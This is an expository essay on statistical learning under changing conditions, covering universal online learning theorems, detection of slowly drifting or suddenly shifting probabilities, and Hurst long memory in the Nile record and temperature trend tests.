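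An agent also can't tell i.i.d. tosses from exchangeable ones by looking at a single history. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases of 0.3 and 0.7, and tosses it for ever. Before the choice, the tosses are exchangeable but not independent. The agent then sees either 30 per cent heads or 70 per cent heads, and either record looks like i.i.d. tosses of a single coin.

An agent may also discover the failure too late. If the doubling coin is tossed once a day, its first ten runs take less than three years, but the fifteenth takes 45. An agent that starts its record on the first day of that run will see the same outcome every day until the run ends. A record without changes is exchangeable, so none of these tests would raise a genuine alarm before then.

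### What stationarity allows

Since an agent can't establish that its data are exchangeable, theorists have studied what it can do under weaker assumptions. One of these is stationarity, which requires only that the probabilities don't depend on the date. It excludes the doubling sequence, because its short runs occur only at the beginning. Under stationarity, the frequency of every pattern converges with probability 1. If each frequency also converges to the same value in every history, except for a set of histories with total probability zero, the process is *ergodic* in the sense that forecasters use.

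This isn't enough for an agent that wants its forecast for the next toss to become reliable and stay so. *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a full proof of a theorem by David Bailey and Boris Ryabko, whose own proofs were unpublished or only sketched. The theorem concerns a forecasting rule's error, which is the difference between the rule's probability of heads and the true probability given all the tosses so far. For any rule, there is a stationary ergodic sequence of heads and tails on which, with a probability of at least 1/8, the error exceeds any given level below 1/4 infinitely many times.

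The proof sets an opponent against the rule. A hidden counter goes from 0 to 1 to 2. From 2 upwards, it either climbs one step or falls back to 0, each with probability 1/2. The agent sees tails when the counter is at 0 or 1 and heads when it is at 2, 4, 6 or any higher even number. For each odd number from 3 up, the opponent decides in advance whether the agent will see heads or tails.

Suppose the counter reaches 10 for the first time. It will either fall back, which shows tails, or climb to 11, which the agent has never seen. The true probability of heads is 0 if the opponent has assigned tails to 11 and 1/2 if it has assigned heads, so any forecast is wrong by at least 1/4 in one of these cases. The opponent knows the agent's rule, so it can choose the assignment that makes the error large in at least half of the histories that begin with the counter at 0, which have a total probability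 of 1/4. The same thing happens at 12, 14 and every even number after that.

These failures become very rare. The counter is at 20 only about once in a million tosses, so the agent meets about ten failures in its first million tosses. Györfi and colleagues note that there are forecasting rules for which, on any stationary ergodic process, the probability of an error above any given size at toss n goes to zero as n grows. No error can be larger than 1, so the expected error also goes to zero, and so does the expected average error over all tosses so far. An agent can therefore forecast accurately on nearly every toss and still never stop making occasional large errors.

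An agent can do better on easier problems. Donald Ornstein showed in 1978 that an agent can work out the probabilities for one fixed day from records that reach further and further into the past. An agent that wants only the probability of heads given the last five outcomes can count what followed those five outcomes before, but this works only if the same outcomes come up again. If the observations can take infinitely many values, a counterpart of Bailey and Ryabko's theorem applies even to forecasts based on the latest observation alone, with errors of 1/8 instead of 1/4.

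Simpler forecasting methods work if the influence of the distant past fades quickly enough. Györfi and colleagues consider such conditions plausible but hard to check, and they knew of virtually no work on inferring them from data. The coffee drinker's bound on carryover was hard to check for the same reason.

### Learning whenever learning is possible

The computer scientist Steve Hanneke thinks that theorists chose assumptions like independence and stationarity mainly for convenience. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) argues that the assumption a learner can't do without is that learning is possible, since anyone who sets out to learn has already assumed it. He calls this an optimist's decision theory, and looks for a rule that learns under this assumption alone.

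In his setting, the agent sees an input each day and predicts an answer. The input might be how much coffee the drinker had and how noisy the street was, and the answer whether she sleeps badly. A fixed but unknown function determines the answer from the input, with no element of chance. The inputs may come from any process at all. A process *admits universal learning* if there is a rule whose long-run average error on it goes to zero with probability 1, whichever function is the true one. (The function must be measurable, which excludes only very strange ones.)

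The answer depends on what the agent sees. In *inductive* learning, the agent sees the correct answers for a number of days and must then commit to one prediction rule. In *self-adaptive* learning, it continues to see inputs but no more answers. In *online* learning, it sees the correct answer after each prediction. Hanneke proved that, when errors are bounded in size, a process admits universal inductive learning, and likewise universal self-adaptive learning, exactly when it meets the following condition. For every sequence of sets of inputs in which each set is contained in the one before and no input is in all of them, consider the upper limit, over time, of the fraction of inputs that fall in the kth set. The expected value of this limit must go to zero as k grows.

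All stationary processes meet this condition, and so do some whose frequencies never settle. One of Hanneke's examples alternates between two inputs in runs that triple in length. The agent only needs to learn two answers, so it doesn't matter how long it waits to see each input again. Hanneke also found a single self-adaptive rule that learns on every process meeting the condition. No inductive rule can do this if the inputs form a continuum such as the real numbers.

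Online learning is possible for more processes than inductive learning is. Suppose the input is the number of the current run, so that the agent sees 1 once, 2 twice, 3 four times and so on. An online agent that remembers every answer makes at most one mistake per run, or at most ten in the first 1,023 tosses, whatever function maps inputs to answers. An inductive agent that stops getting answers after the tenth run has learned nothing about the runs that make up nearly all of its future.

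*Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) answers two questions that Hanneke had left open. The first answer, again for errors of bounded size, is that a process admits universal online learning exactly when, for every division of the possible inputs into countably many bins, the number of different bins visited in the first T days becomes, with probability 1, a vanishing share of T. This condition is necessary because, if a fair coin determined the answer for each bin, the agent could only guess on its first visit to each one, so it would go on making mistakes as long as a fixed share of its days led to new bins.

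Blanchard's other result is a single rule that learns on every process meeting this condition. It finds the past case most similar to the new input and predicts the same answer, but it deletes each past case after using it twice. The ordinary version of the method keeps every case, and it can fail because one misleading case may be the nearest match for an unlimited number of later inputs.

The condition is hard to meet for an agent with one history. If the date might matter, it has to be part of the input, and each day is then a new bin. No rule can learn every function of the date, because any sequence of heads and tails is such a function. An agent that uses its whole history as input has the same problem, since its history never repeats.

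When universal learning is impossible, an optimist's rule can fail where another rule would have succeeded. Hanneke finds it reassuring that if an optimist's rule fails at its objective, no other rule could have met it, but the objective is to learn every function, and an agent faces only one. Suppose we give Blanchard's rule the number of each toss as its input. The most similar past input is always the number of the previous toss, so the rule predicts that each outcome will repeat the last. It does very well on the doubling sequence, but if the coin alternates, it gets every toss after the first wrong, while an agent that always predicted a change would get them all right.

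The optimist can't check the assumption either. Hanneke shows that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process admits universal learning, even with unlimited data. He concludes that the possibility of learning "truly is an assumption, rather than a testable hypothesis".

The assumption also becomes much stronger when there is no limit to how bad a mistake can be. *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke, 2022) proves that the agent can then learn every function only if, with probability 1, it meets a finite number of different inputs. In that case, the agent can memorize the answers and doesn't need to generalize.

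### Narrowing down what there is to learn

An agent can make weaker assumptions about its inputs if it makes stronger ones about the function. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) considers questions with yes-or-no answers and requires every finite stretch of answers to fit some function in a known class. For example, the coffee drinker may assume that caffeine spoils her sleep whenever the dose reaches some unknown limit.

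Suppose an opponent chooses the doses. It starts with 100 mg, then gives 50 mg if that dose spoils her sleep or 150 mg if it doesn't, always picking the middle of the remaining range so that both answers are possible. If the opponent knows her forecasting rule, it can plan a sequence of doses and a limit that make her wrong every night. A different rule, with the right limit built in, would make no mistakes on those doses. So for each sequence of doses, some rule learns on it, but no single rule learns on all of them.

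Hanneke and Wang show exactly when this happens. A class has an *infinite Littlestone tree* if an opponent can keep asking questions forever, choosing each one based on the earlier answers, so that both answers are always possible. It has an *infinite VCL tree* if the opponent can do the same while asking one question in the first round, two at once in the second, three in the third and so on, with every combination of answers always possible. The class of unknown limits has an infinite Littlestone tree, but it has no infinite VCL tree, because a smaller dose can't spoil her sleep if a larger one doesn't.

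Their main theorems are these:

- Every process admits universal online learning for a class if and only if the class has no infinite VCL tree.
- Every process does so, and a single rule learns on all of them, if and only if the class has no infinite Littlestone tree.

If a class has an infinite VCL tree, a process admits learning exactly when some countable list of fixed predictors meets the following condition. For any answers the class allows, the average error of the best of the first iₙ predictors on the list must go to zero, for some iₙ whose logarithm grows more slowly than n. A single rule learns on all such processes exactly when one list works for all of them. Hanneke and Wang also prove that the same conditions apply when the answers don't fit the class and the agent tries only to do as well, on average, as the best function the class allows.

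The opponent's strategy against the coffee drinker works only if doses can be specified with unlimited precision. If she measures doses in whole milligrams up to 200, there are 202 possibilities for the limit, including the possibility that none of these doses affects her. She can forecast the outcome that follows from most of the remaining possibilities. Each mistake then rules out at least half of them, so she makes at most seven mistakes, regardless of the doses and their order.

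*Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) extends the question to more than two possible answers. Every process admits universal online learning for a class if and only if the class has no infinite "indifferent LCLL tree", a more elaborate variant of the Littlestone tree. As in the earlier theorems, the agent must choose the class of functions without knowing whether it contains the true function.

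## A coin whose bias drifts: how slow a change can be detected

All of these rules learn a function that stays the same. But an agent's surroundings may change while it learns, and too slowly for it to detect the change from its record. Suppose a coin's tosses are independent, and its probability of heads starts at 1/2 and rises by one millionth with each toss. After 10,000 tosses the probability is only 0.51, but if the rise continues, the coin will always land heads after 500,000 tosses.

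An agent could look for the change by comparing the share of heads in the first and second halves of its record. Let δ be the drift per toss and n the number of tosses. Each toss in the second half comes n/2 tosses after its counterpart in the first, so the shares should differ by about δn/2. Chance also makes them differ. For a coin near 1/2, each half's share has a variance of 1/(2n), so the difference has a variance of 1/n. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is therefore 1/√n, and the drift moves the result by

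(δn/2) ÷ (1/√n) = δn^(3/2)/2 standard errors.

After 10,000 tosses the signal is 0.5 standard errors. A test that raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of steady coins would then detect the drift only about 13 per cent of the time. The signal reaches 3 standard errors after about 33,000 tosses. Fitting a straight line to the record, which also uses the order of the tosses within each half, reduces the number needed to 30,000. If the agent doesn't know where the coin started, no other test can do noticeably better, including the tests of exchangeability that detected the doubling coin.

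Detecting a drift 1,000 times slower takes 100 times as many tosses. In a record of n tosses, the agent can reliably detect a steady drift only if it adds up to at least about 6/√n over the whole record. For the coffee drinker to detect a drift in her two-year diary, her chance of a bad night would have to rise by more than 20 percentage points. With a ten-year diary, a rise of nearly 10 points would be enough.

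### How much of the past to use

An agent often needs to know only how likely heads is now, not whether the coin is drifting. It can estimate the current chance of heads by the share of heads in the last r tosses. The standard error is 1/(2√r), so a larger r makes the estimate less noisy. But the average toss in the window is r/2 tosses old, so if the bias drifts by δ per toss, the estimate lags behind it by δr/2.

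| Tosses used | Lag | Standard error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 6,300 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| 30,000 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives r = 1/(2δ)^(2/3), or about 6,300 tosses for this coin. (Minimizing the expected squared error instead gives about 7,900.) The sum is then about 0.94 × δ^(1/3), so the error is proportional to the cube root of the drift rate. The coin would have to drift 1,000 times more slowly for the error to be ten times smaller. A longer record doesn't help, because the older tosses reflect the coin's earlier bias.

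The agent needs to know δ to use the formula, but the best window is too short to estimate δ from. When r = 1/(2δ)^(2/3), the expected difference between the window's two halves is only a quarter of a standard error, whatever the drift rate.

An agent that knew the drift was steady could do better by fitting a line to the whole record and taking its value at the latest toss. The standard error would be 1/√n, or about 0.003 after 100,000 tosses. But if the drift had changed direction partway through, the line could be badly wrong. The cube root comes from allowing the drift to change direction at any time.

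### Learning a target that moves

In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) introduced their version of the problem with Rip van Winkle, who slept for 20 years and woke out of step with the world. They asked how long he could nap at a time "before losing touch with the world".

In this model, the learner gets one random yes-or-no question each time he wakes, answers it, and learns the correct answer before going back to sleep. A function from a known class determines the correct answers. While he sleeps, the function may change on at most a share Δ of the questions, weighted by how likely they are to come up. An opponent chooses the changes in advance. Without a limit on Δ, the opponent could toss a coin each time to choose between "always yes" and "always no", and no learner could do better than guess.

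Helmbold and Long proved that a learner can keep its probability of a mistake below ε if the drift rate Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d log(1/ε)). The number d is the *VC dimension* of the class, the size of the largest set of questions for which the class allows every combination of answers. For the coffee drinker's unknown caffeine limit, d is 1. The method keeps only the most recent examples, about (d/ε) log(1/ε) of them, and predicts with a function from the class that disagrees with as few of them as possible. Helmbold and Long also showed that, for two common classes, no method can tolerate a drift faster than a constant times ε²/d.

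The error therefore scales with the square root of the drift rate, whereas the coin's error scales with the cube root. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a drift rate of one millionth allows an error of 0.001, compared with 0.01 for the coin. The error is smaller because each question has a definite answer, so one example gives much more information than one toss of a nearly fair coin.

Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions on how fast the distribution of examples can change if some method is to keep its mistakes acceptably rare. He also considered answers that depend partly on chance. For that case, *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* shows that an agent can come within ε of the best function in its class if the drift is at most a constant times ε³/(d log(1/ε)), and that a drift limit of order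 ε³/d is necessary. The achievable ε therefore grows roughly as the cube root of the drift, as it does for the coin. The cube root also appears in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026), which studies computationally efficient methods when the recorded answers are sometimes wrong.

Most of these methods must be given a limit on the drift rate to choose their window. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, removed this requirement, solving a problem that Hanneke and Yang had noted in 2019. Their method starts with a window containing only the latest observation. At each step it compares the estimate from the last r observations with the estimate from the last 2r. If the two agree to within a margin set by the noise, it doubles the window. Otherwise it stops and uses the last r observations.

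The method avoids estimating the drift, which Mazzetto and Upfal say is often impossible to do. It works because a drift too small to change the result of the comparison adds little to the error from noise. They prove that, with high probability, the final error is at most a constant times the best error bound available to someone who knew the drift. If there is no drift, the method uses at least half of the record.

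The constant can be large. If the agent accepts a 5 per cent chance of failure, uses the margins from the proof and has a long enough record of the drifting coin, it would keep doubling its window until it reached about 131,000 tosses. Its estimate would then lag by about 0.066, seven times the error with the best window. Less cautious margins would do better on this coin, but the proof wouldn't cover them.

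The observations must also be independent, even though their distribution may change at every step.

Later work refines the method for particular settings. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) also estimates the noise from the data, which can give a tighter guarantee when the distribution is simple. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (2026) chooses windows for many devices that train a shared model but whose data drift at different rates. It doesn't claim to adapt efficiently to every kind of drift under its weakest assumptions about the data.

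### Sudden shifts

A sudden change should be easier to detect. The usual method is the *CUSUM* procedure, which Page published in 1954. Suppose an agent is watching for a shift in a coin's bias from 0.50 to 0.51. It keeps a score, adding log(0.51/0.50), or about 0.0198, for each head and subtracting about 0.0202 for each tail. Whenever the score falls below zero, the agent resets it to zero. On average, the score falls by 0.0002 per toss before the shift and rises by 0.0002 after it. The agent raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

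A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which measurements have a standard deviation of 1 and their average rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500. The procedure detects the change 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raises a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

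Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how good this trade-off can be. He judged a procedure by its average delay in the worst case, over all possible times of the change and all possible records before it. As Xie and colleagues explain, when false alarms become very rare, the shortest achievable delay approaches

log(average time between false alarms) ÷ D,

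and CUSUM achieves it. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the distributions after and before the shift, which measures how much evidence of the shift an average observation provides. It is the 0.0002 by which the score tends to rise. With one false alarm per million tosses, the formula gives 13.8/0.0002, or about 69,000 tosses.

This formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and one per million tosses is not rare enough for so small a shift. An agent that sets its threshold at 13.8 does wait nearly as long as the formula predicts, but it gets a false alarm only about once in five billion tosses. According to a standard approximation that treats the score as changing continuously, a threshold of 5.3 gives about one false alarm per million tosses and a delay of roughly 22,000 tosses. That delay is still more than twice the 10,000 tosses that the drifting coin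 takes to move from 0.50 to 0.51.

Smaller shifts take much longer to detect, because D is roughly proportional to the square of the change in bias. Under Lorden's formula, a shift from 0.500 to 0.505 takes four times as long to detect as a shift from 0.500 to 0.510. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) finds the same pattern for changes in an average. An agent can detect any fixed change with a delay that grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, but the constants in that delay get larger as the change gets smaller.

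An agent may not know the coin's exact bias before or after the shift. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves a lower bound that covers this case. The bound replaces D with the divergence of the new distribution from whichever possible earlier distribution is hardest to tell apart from it. If the agent assumes only that the bias was at most 0.50 before the shift to 0.51, the hardest case is 0.50 and the formula still gives 69,000. If the agent allows any earlier bias up to 0.505, the formula gives about 276,000.

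These results assume that the data are i.i.d. before the shift and again afterwards, which a drifting coin's tosses never are.

### A hundred quiet years

Some shifts are so rare that the agent's record doesn't contain one. Suppose a town has had no major earthquake in 100 years of records. If major earthquakes never happen there, the probability of that record is 1. If each year has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of one, the probability is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.99. The record therefore favours "never" by a factor of only 1.01, even though the probability of a major earthquake in the next 10,000 years is 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.63 under the second.

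It would take about 23,000 quiet years to favour "never" by a factor of ten. The 100 quiet years are evidence against frequent earthquakes, since a yearly chance of 5 per cent would leave a century quiet only 0.6 per cent of the time. But they provide almost no evidence for choosing among chances much smaller than 1 in 100, so the forecast for the distant future depends on the prior.

| Prior for the yearly chance, before the 100 quiet years | Probability of a shift next year | Probability of a shift in the next 10,000 years |
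|---|---|---|
| Certainly zero | 0 | 0 |
| Half on zero, half on 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.31 |
| Half on zero, half spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| All spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last row is Laplace's rule. Given the same century of data, an agent that uses this rule and one that uses the row above both think an earthquake next year is unlikely. But the agent using Laplace's rule is almost sure there will be an earthquake in the next 10,000 years, while the other is almost sure there won't.

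Records from other towns could also help. A hundred towns with 100 quiet years each provide 10,000 quiet years, which favour "never" by a factor of about 2.7. This works only if the towns have the same risk and their earthquakes are independent, and the agent needs some knowledge of geology to judge either condition.

### How well people detect shifts

In *Learning to Detect Change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) told participants the exact chance of a shift, so they didn't have to supply a prior. A computer drew ten balls, starting from a bin with mostly red balls. Before each draw, it had a fixed chance of switching permanently to a bin with mostly blue ones. After each ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. Each answer earned up to 8 cents, with more for greater accuracy.

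The 240 participants each played 20 rounds in one of twelve versions of the game. The chance of a switch was 2, 5, 10 or 20 per cent per draw, and the first bin held 60, 75 or 90 per cent red balls, with the proportions reversed in the second. Participants knew these numbers, and after each round they saw which bin every ball had come from. They earned $11.05 on average, about 15 per cent less than the $12.95 that someone using Bayes' rule would have earned.

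Their mistakes followed a pattern called *system neglect*, in which people pay too much attention to the latest signals and too little to the process that produces them. Suppose the first two balls are blue. If the first bin is 60 per cent red and a switch has a 5 per cent chance, the probability that the switch has happened is 0.17. If the first bin is 90 per cent red and a switch has a 20 per cent chance, that probability is about 0.97. (The paper gives 0.92, which is the value for a 10 per cent chance.) Someone who answers 0.6 in both cases overreacts in the first and underreacts in the second. Participants adjusted to the version they were playing, but not enough. They overreacted most when signals were noisy and switches rare, and underreacted most when signals were clear and switches common.

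With practice, average earnings rose slightly, from 84 per cent of the Bayesian's in the first four rounds to 87 per cent in the last four, but participants improved much more in some versions than in others. They tended to learn less when a blue ball that suggested a switch was often followed by a red one that suggested the opposite. The frequency of these reversals alone accounted for 40 per cent of the differences in learning between versions. Li and colleagues treat this finding cautiously because it rests on twelve data points and they didn't vary the feedback directly.

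The experiment used sudden shifts with known probabilities, so it doesn't show how people would handle a slow drift. But Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen that found system neglect when the quantity people were forecasting changed continuously. The drifting coin also gives noisy signals in a fairly stable environment, and those are the conditions in which participants were most likely to see changes that hadn't happened. If people treat the coin the same way, they will react to many chance runs of heads long before the drift is detectable.

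### Whether an undetectable change matters

An agent can safely ignore some changes that no test can detect. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first pays 1 with probability 0.8. The second has a hidden setting of 0 or 1, chosen each time by a fresh flip of a fair coin, and pays that amount. The agent's experience is the same whether we describe the second action's chance of paying 1 as constantly changing between 0 and 1 or as always 1/2.

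Liu and colleagues argue that a definition of a changing environment should classify two environments the same way if no agent could tell them apart. Otherwise, researchers may fault a good agent for not doing what no agent could do. For example, someone who knew the hidden settings might earn 0.9 per turn on average, while an agent without that knowledge can do no better than take the first action every time and earn 0.8. Under a common measure of regret, that agent's regret would grow by 0.1 per turn forever.

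The two descriptions of the second action agree about every observation, past and future. A drifting coin and a steady one, by contrast, are hard to tell apart for the first 10,000 tosses but behave very differently later. Whether the agent can ignore the drift therefore depends on how far ahead it needs to forecast.

Suppose the agent has 10,000 tosses and the drift gives a signal of less than 3 standard errors. The drift rate must then be below 6 millionths per toss. Over the next 1,000 tosses, the bias would change by less than 0.006, which is about the same as the 0.005 standard error in the agent's estimate of an unchanging bias. Ignoring the drift does little harm to a forecast this short, but over the next 100,000 tosses the bias could change by up to 0.6.

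A test that fails to detect drift does not show that the drift is zero. Suppose the agent fits a line to the 10,000 tosses and happens to get the correct slope of one millionth per toss. Its 95 per cent confidence interval still runs from −2.4 to +4.4 millionths. Over the next 100,000 tosses, a drift at the lower end of this interval would reduce the probability of heads by 0.24, and one at the upper end would raise it by 0.44. An agent that assumed no drift would still forecast about 0.505 at the end of those tosses, when the true probability would be 0.61.

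A small change can also matter within the record if the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose a town's highest tide each year follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 millimetres, each year is independent of the others, and the sea rises by 1 millimetre a year. After a century, the averages of the two halves of the record should differ by 50 millimetres, with a standard error of 40, so the rise is hard to distinguish from chance. But a sea wall that began 600 millimetres above the average highest tide is now 500 above it, and the yearly chance of a flood has risen from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 160. The town has most likely had no flood in that century, so counting floods would probably not reveal the change either. If high years tend to cluster, as they do in many natural records, the rise is even harder to detect.

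## The Nile records: telling slow change from long memory

The Nile has one of the most studied records in which high and low years cluster. People in Cairo measured the river's level for centuries with a gauge called the Roda Nilometer. Koutsoyiannis's *Hydrological Persistence and the Hurst Phenomenon* plots the lowest level in each year from 622 to 1284, a total of 663 values. Low levels cluster around the year 780 and high ones around 1110.

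### Hurst's reservoirs

The British hydrologist Harold Edwin Hurst worked in Egypt on how to store enough water in wet periods to last through dry ones. The storage needed depends on the order of wet and dry years. Suppose a river delivers 12 units of water in each of three years and 8 in each of the next three. A reservoir that releases the average of 10 units every year must store 2 units in each of the first three years, so it needs room for 6. If the wet and dry years alternate, it needs room for only 2.

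Hurst computed this storage, R, for about 900 yearly series of river flows, rainfall and lake levels, and divided it by the standard deviation, S, of each series. *The scientific legacy of Harold Edwin Hurst* (O'Connell, Koutsoyiannis and colleagues, 2016) describes the results, which he published in 1951. If the years were independent, R/S would be about 1.25√n for a record of n years. Hurst found that it grew more like (n/2)^0.73. Over 1,000 years, the reservoir would need to hold about 40 standard deviations if the years were independent, but about 93 by Hurst's formula.

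The exponent is now called the *Hurst exponent*, H. It is 0.5 for independent data and, over a long enough record, for data in which the influence of the past dies out quickly. The closer H is to 1, the larger the slow swings are compared with the yearly ones. Hurst's estimates for single series ran from 0.46 to 0.96. For the 663-year Nile record, *Nature's style* (Cohn and Lins, 2005) cites an estimate by Jan Beran and Yuanhua Feng that corresponds to H = 0.89.

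### What long memory costs

A series has *long memory* if the correlation between two years falls so slowly with the time between them that the correlations add up to infinity. The average of n independent years has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single year. With long memory, the standard error is about σ/n^(1−H). An average of n such years is therefore only as precise as an average of

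n′ = n^(2−2H)

independent ones. With H = 0.8, 100 years are worth 100^0.4, or about 6.

| H | What 100 years are worth | What 1,000 years are worth | How many times longer the record must be to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 251 | 6 |
| 0.73 | 12 | 42 | 13 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
| 0.89 | 3 | 5 | 545 |

At H = 0.89, the 663 years of the Nile record are equivalent to about four independent years. O'Connell and colleagues report that the longest temperature record Koutsoyiannis and Alberto Montanari examined had 1,979 values, equivalent to about three independent ones.

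Long memory also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the standard deviation of a river's yearly flow is 20 per cent of its average. Suppose also that, over a century, the average flow was 10 per cent lower in the second half than in the first. If the years are independent, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 4 per cent, so the drop is 2.5 standard errors, and chance would seldom produce one so large. With H = 0.8, the standard error is 9 per cent and the drop is only 1.1 standard errors. The record would have to cover about 5,800 years for a 10 per cent difference between its halves to reach 2.5 standard errors.

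### Two explanations of one record

The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot and his co-authors gave the first statistical explanation of Hurst's finding in 1968. In their model, *fractional Gaussian noise*, each year's value is a weighted sum of all past random shocks, and the weights shrink so slowly with age that even old shocks matter a little. The process is stationary, so its mean never changes, but its values can stay above or below that mean for centuries.

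The hydrologist Vít Klemeš found such long memory physically implausible. A lake's outflow depends on its current level, however the water got there, and Klemes (1976) could not imagine how the temperature in May 1850 could directly influence this month's. In a 1974 paper, which O'Connell and colleagues discuss, he showed that a process without long memory can reproduce Hurst's result. The mean of this process stays at one level for a random number of years and then jumps to another, and the yearly values vary independently around it. Hurst had already generated similar series with playing cards, and the longest, of 4,000 values, gave an exponent of 0.72.

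The two explanations can agree closely. Suppose, for example, that a river's level is the sum of three independent parts. Each year, the first has a 1 per cent chance of jumping to a new random value and otherwise stays the same. The second behaves the same way but with a 25 per cent chance, and the third is new noise every year. They contribute 20, 42 and 38 per cent of the variance respectively.

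| Years apart | Correlation with long memory, H = 0.8 | Correlation with the shifting mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.001 |

The models differ clearly at 500 years, but the Nile record contains only 163 pairs of years that far apart. Even if the years were independent, a correlation computed from so few pairs would have a standard error of about 0.08, twice the difference between the models. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that the available data can't show which explanation is right, and that slowly fading correlations are not evidence of long memory in any physical sense.

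The physical objection is also weaker if many short memories act together. Soil, lakes and groundwater store water for different lengths of time, and the economist Clive Granger showed in 1980 that the sum of many processes whose memories fade at different speeds can have long memory. *A dynamical systems explanation of the Hurst effect and atmospheric low-frequency variability* (Franzke, Osprey and colleagues, 2015) also looks for an explanation that doesn't need infinite memory.

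Klemeš's process is also stationary, because the rule for drawing new means never changes. But Bhattacharya, Gupta and Waymire (1983) proved that a real trend can produce Hurst's effect too. They took a stationary series with only short memory and added a trend of c(m + n)^β in year n, where c ≠ 0 and m ≥ 0. If β is between −½ and 0, the Hurst exponent is 1 + β.

The reason is that the yearly contributions of the trend add up to order n^(1+β), while the noise adds up to only about √n. So when β is above −½, the trend determines the storage R in a long enough record. A β of −0.2 gives H = 0.8. With m = 0, the trend then falls to 40 per cent of its first-year value by year 100 and to 25 per cent by year 1,000. O’Connell and colleagues object that a mean with a trend grows indefinitely and may have no physical justification, but a trend with negative β shrinks towards zero.

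### One warming trend, several levels of significance

Cohn and Lins examined how this ambiguity affects tests for trends. They fitted straight lines to average Northern Hemisphere temperatures from 1856 to 2002, using several models of the year-to-year noise. The p-value is the probability of a trend at least as large as the fitted one if there is no real trend and the noise model is correct.

| Model of the noise | Estimated warming, °C per year | p-value |
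|---|---|---|
| Independent years | 0.0045 | 1.8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| Each year depends on the one before | 0.0047 | 5.2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Long memory | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| Long memory, and each year also depends on the one before | 0.0045 | 0.07 |

The estimates of the warming are nearly the same, but the p-values differ by 25 orders of magnitude. Cohn and Lins also simulated series with long memory and no trend. The standard test assumes independent years and should raise a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. With H around 0.85, it found a significant trend in about half the series, and using longer series did not reduce this rate. A test adjusted for long memory had a false alarm rate close to 5 per cent, and it detected real trends in series without memory almost as well as the standard test.

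They accepted that the planet had warmed, but thought natural dynamics might explain it. They also suggested that statistical significance may be meaningless for poorly understood systems. Within days, the climate scientist Rasmus Benestad replied in *Naturally trendy?* (2005) that they were setting statistics against physics, and asked why the global temperature should behave like a molecule jostled at random. In a later statement, he compared the temperature record with a calculation based on greenhouse gases, ozone and changes in the sun.

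The test has another weakness if greenhouse gases caused the warming. They did not accumulate at a constant rate, so a straight line captures only part of their effect, and the model treats the rest as noise. Some of that noise will look like long memory, which raises the p-value. But anyone who dismisses the 7 per cent for this reason is relying on knowledge about greenhouse gases that isn't in the temperature series.

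### The dispute over "stationarity is dead"

Engineers who design a dam or a flood wall usually assume that the future will vary as the past did. *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) described this as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within "an unchanging envelope of variability". It argued that climate change had made the assumption untenable, at a time when the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure. N. C. Matalas replied in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* (2012) that the announcement was premature.

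Koutsoyiannis and Montanari made the most detailed objection in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts* (2015). They hold that only models can be stationary or nonstationary, and that the world itself is always changing. A stationary model can describe a great deal of change. Their example is an artificial series generated by a stationary process. Its local average has a large rise after 70 steps, a smaller drop after 120, and more jumps between steps 150 and 1,000. Common practice would be to split the first 150 values into three periods, each with its own statistics.

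They accept a nonstationary model only if someone has used knowledge from outside the data to derive how the probabilities change over time, and has then checked the result on data not used to build the model. For example, a hydrologist who knows how a town has spread across a river basin can calculate how run-off has changed. Without such knowledge, they prefer a stationary model with more uncertainty.

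They worry that people who explain past changes too readily will underestimate future risks. In the three-part example, an engineer might treat every past jump in the river's mean as explained and plan only for the remaining noise. That noise accounts for 38 per cent of the variance, so the engineer would plan for swings nearly 40 per cent too small, as measured by standard deviation.

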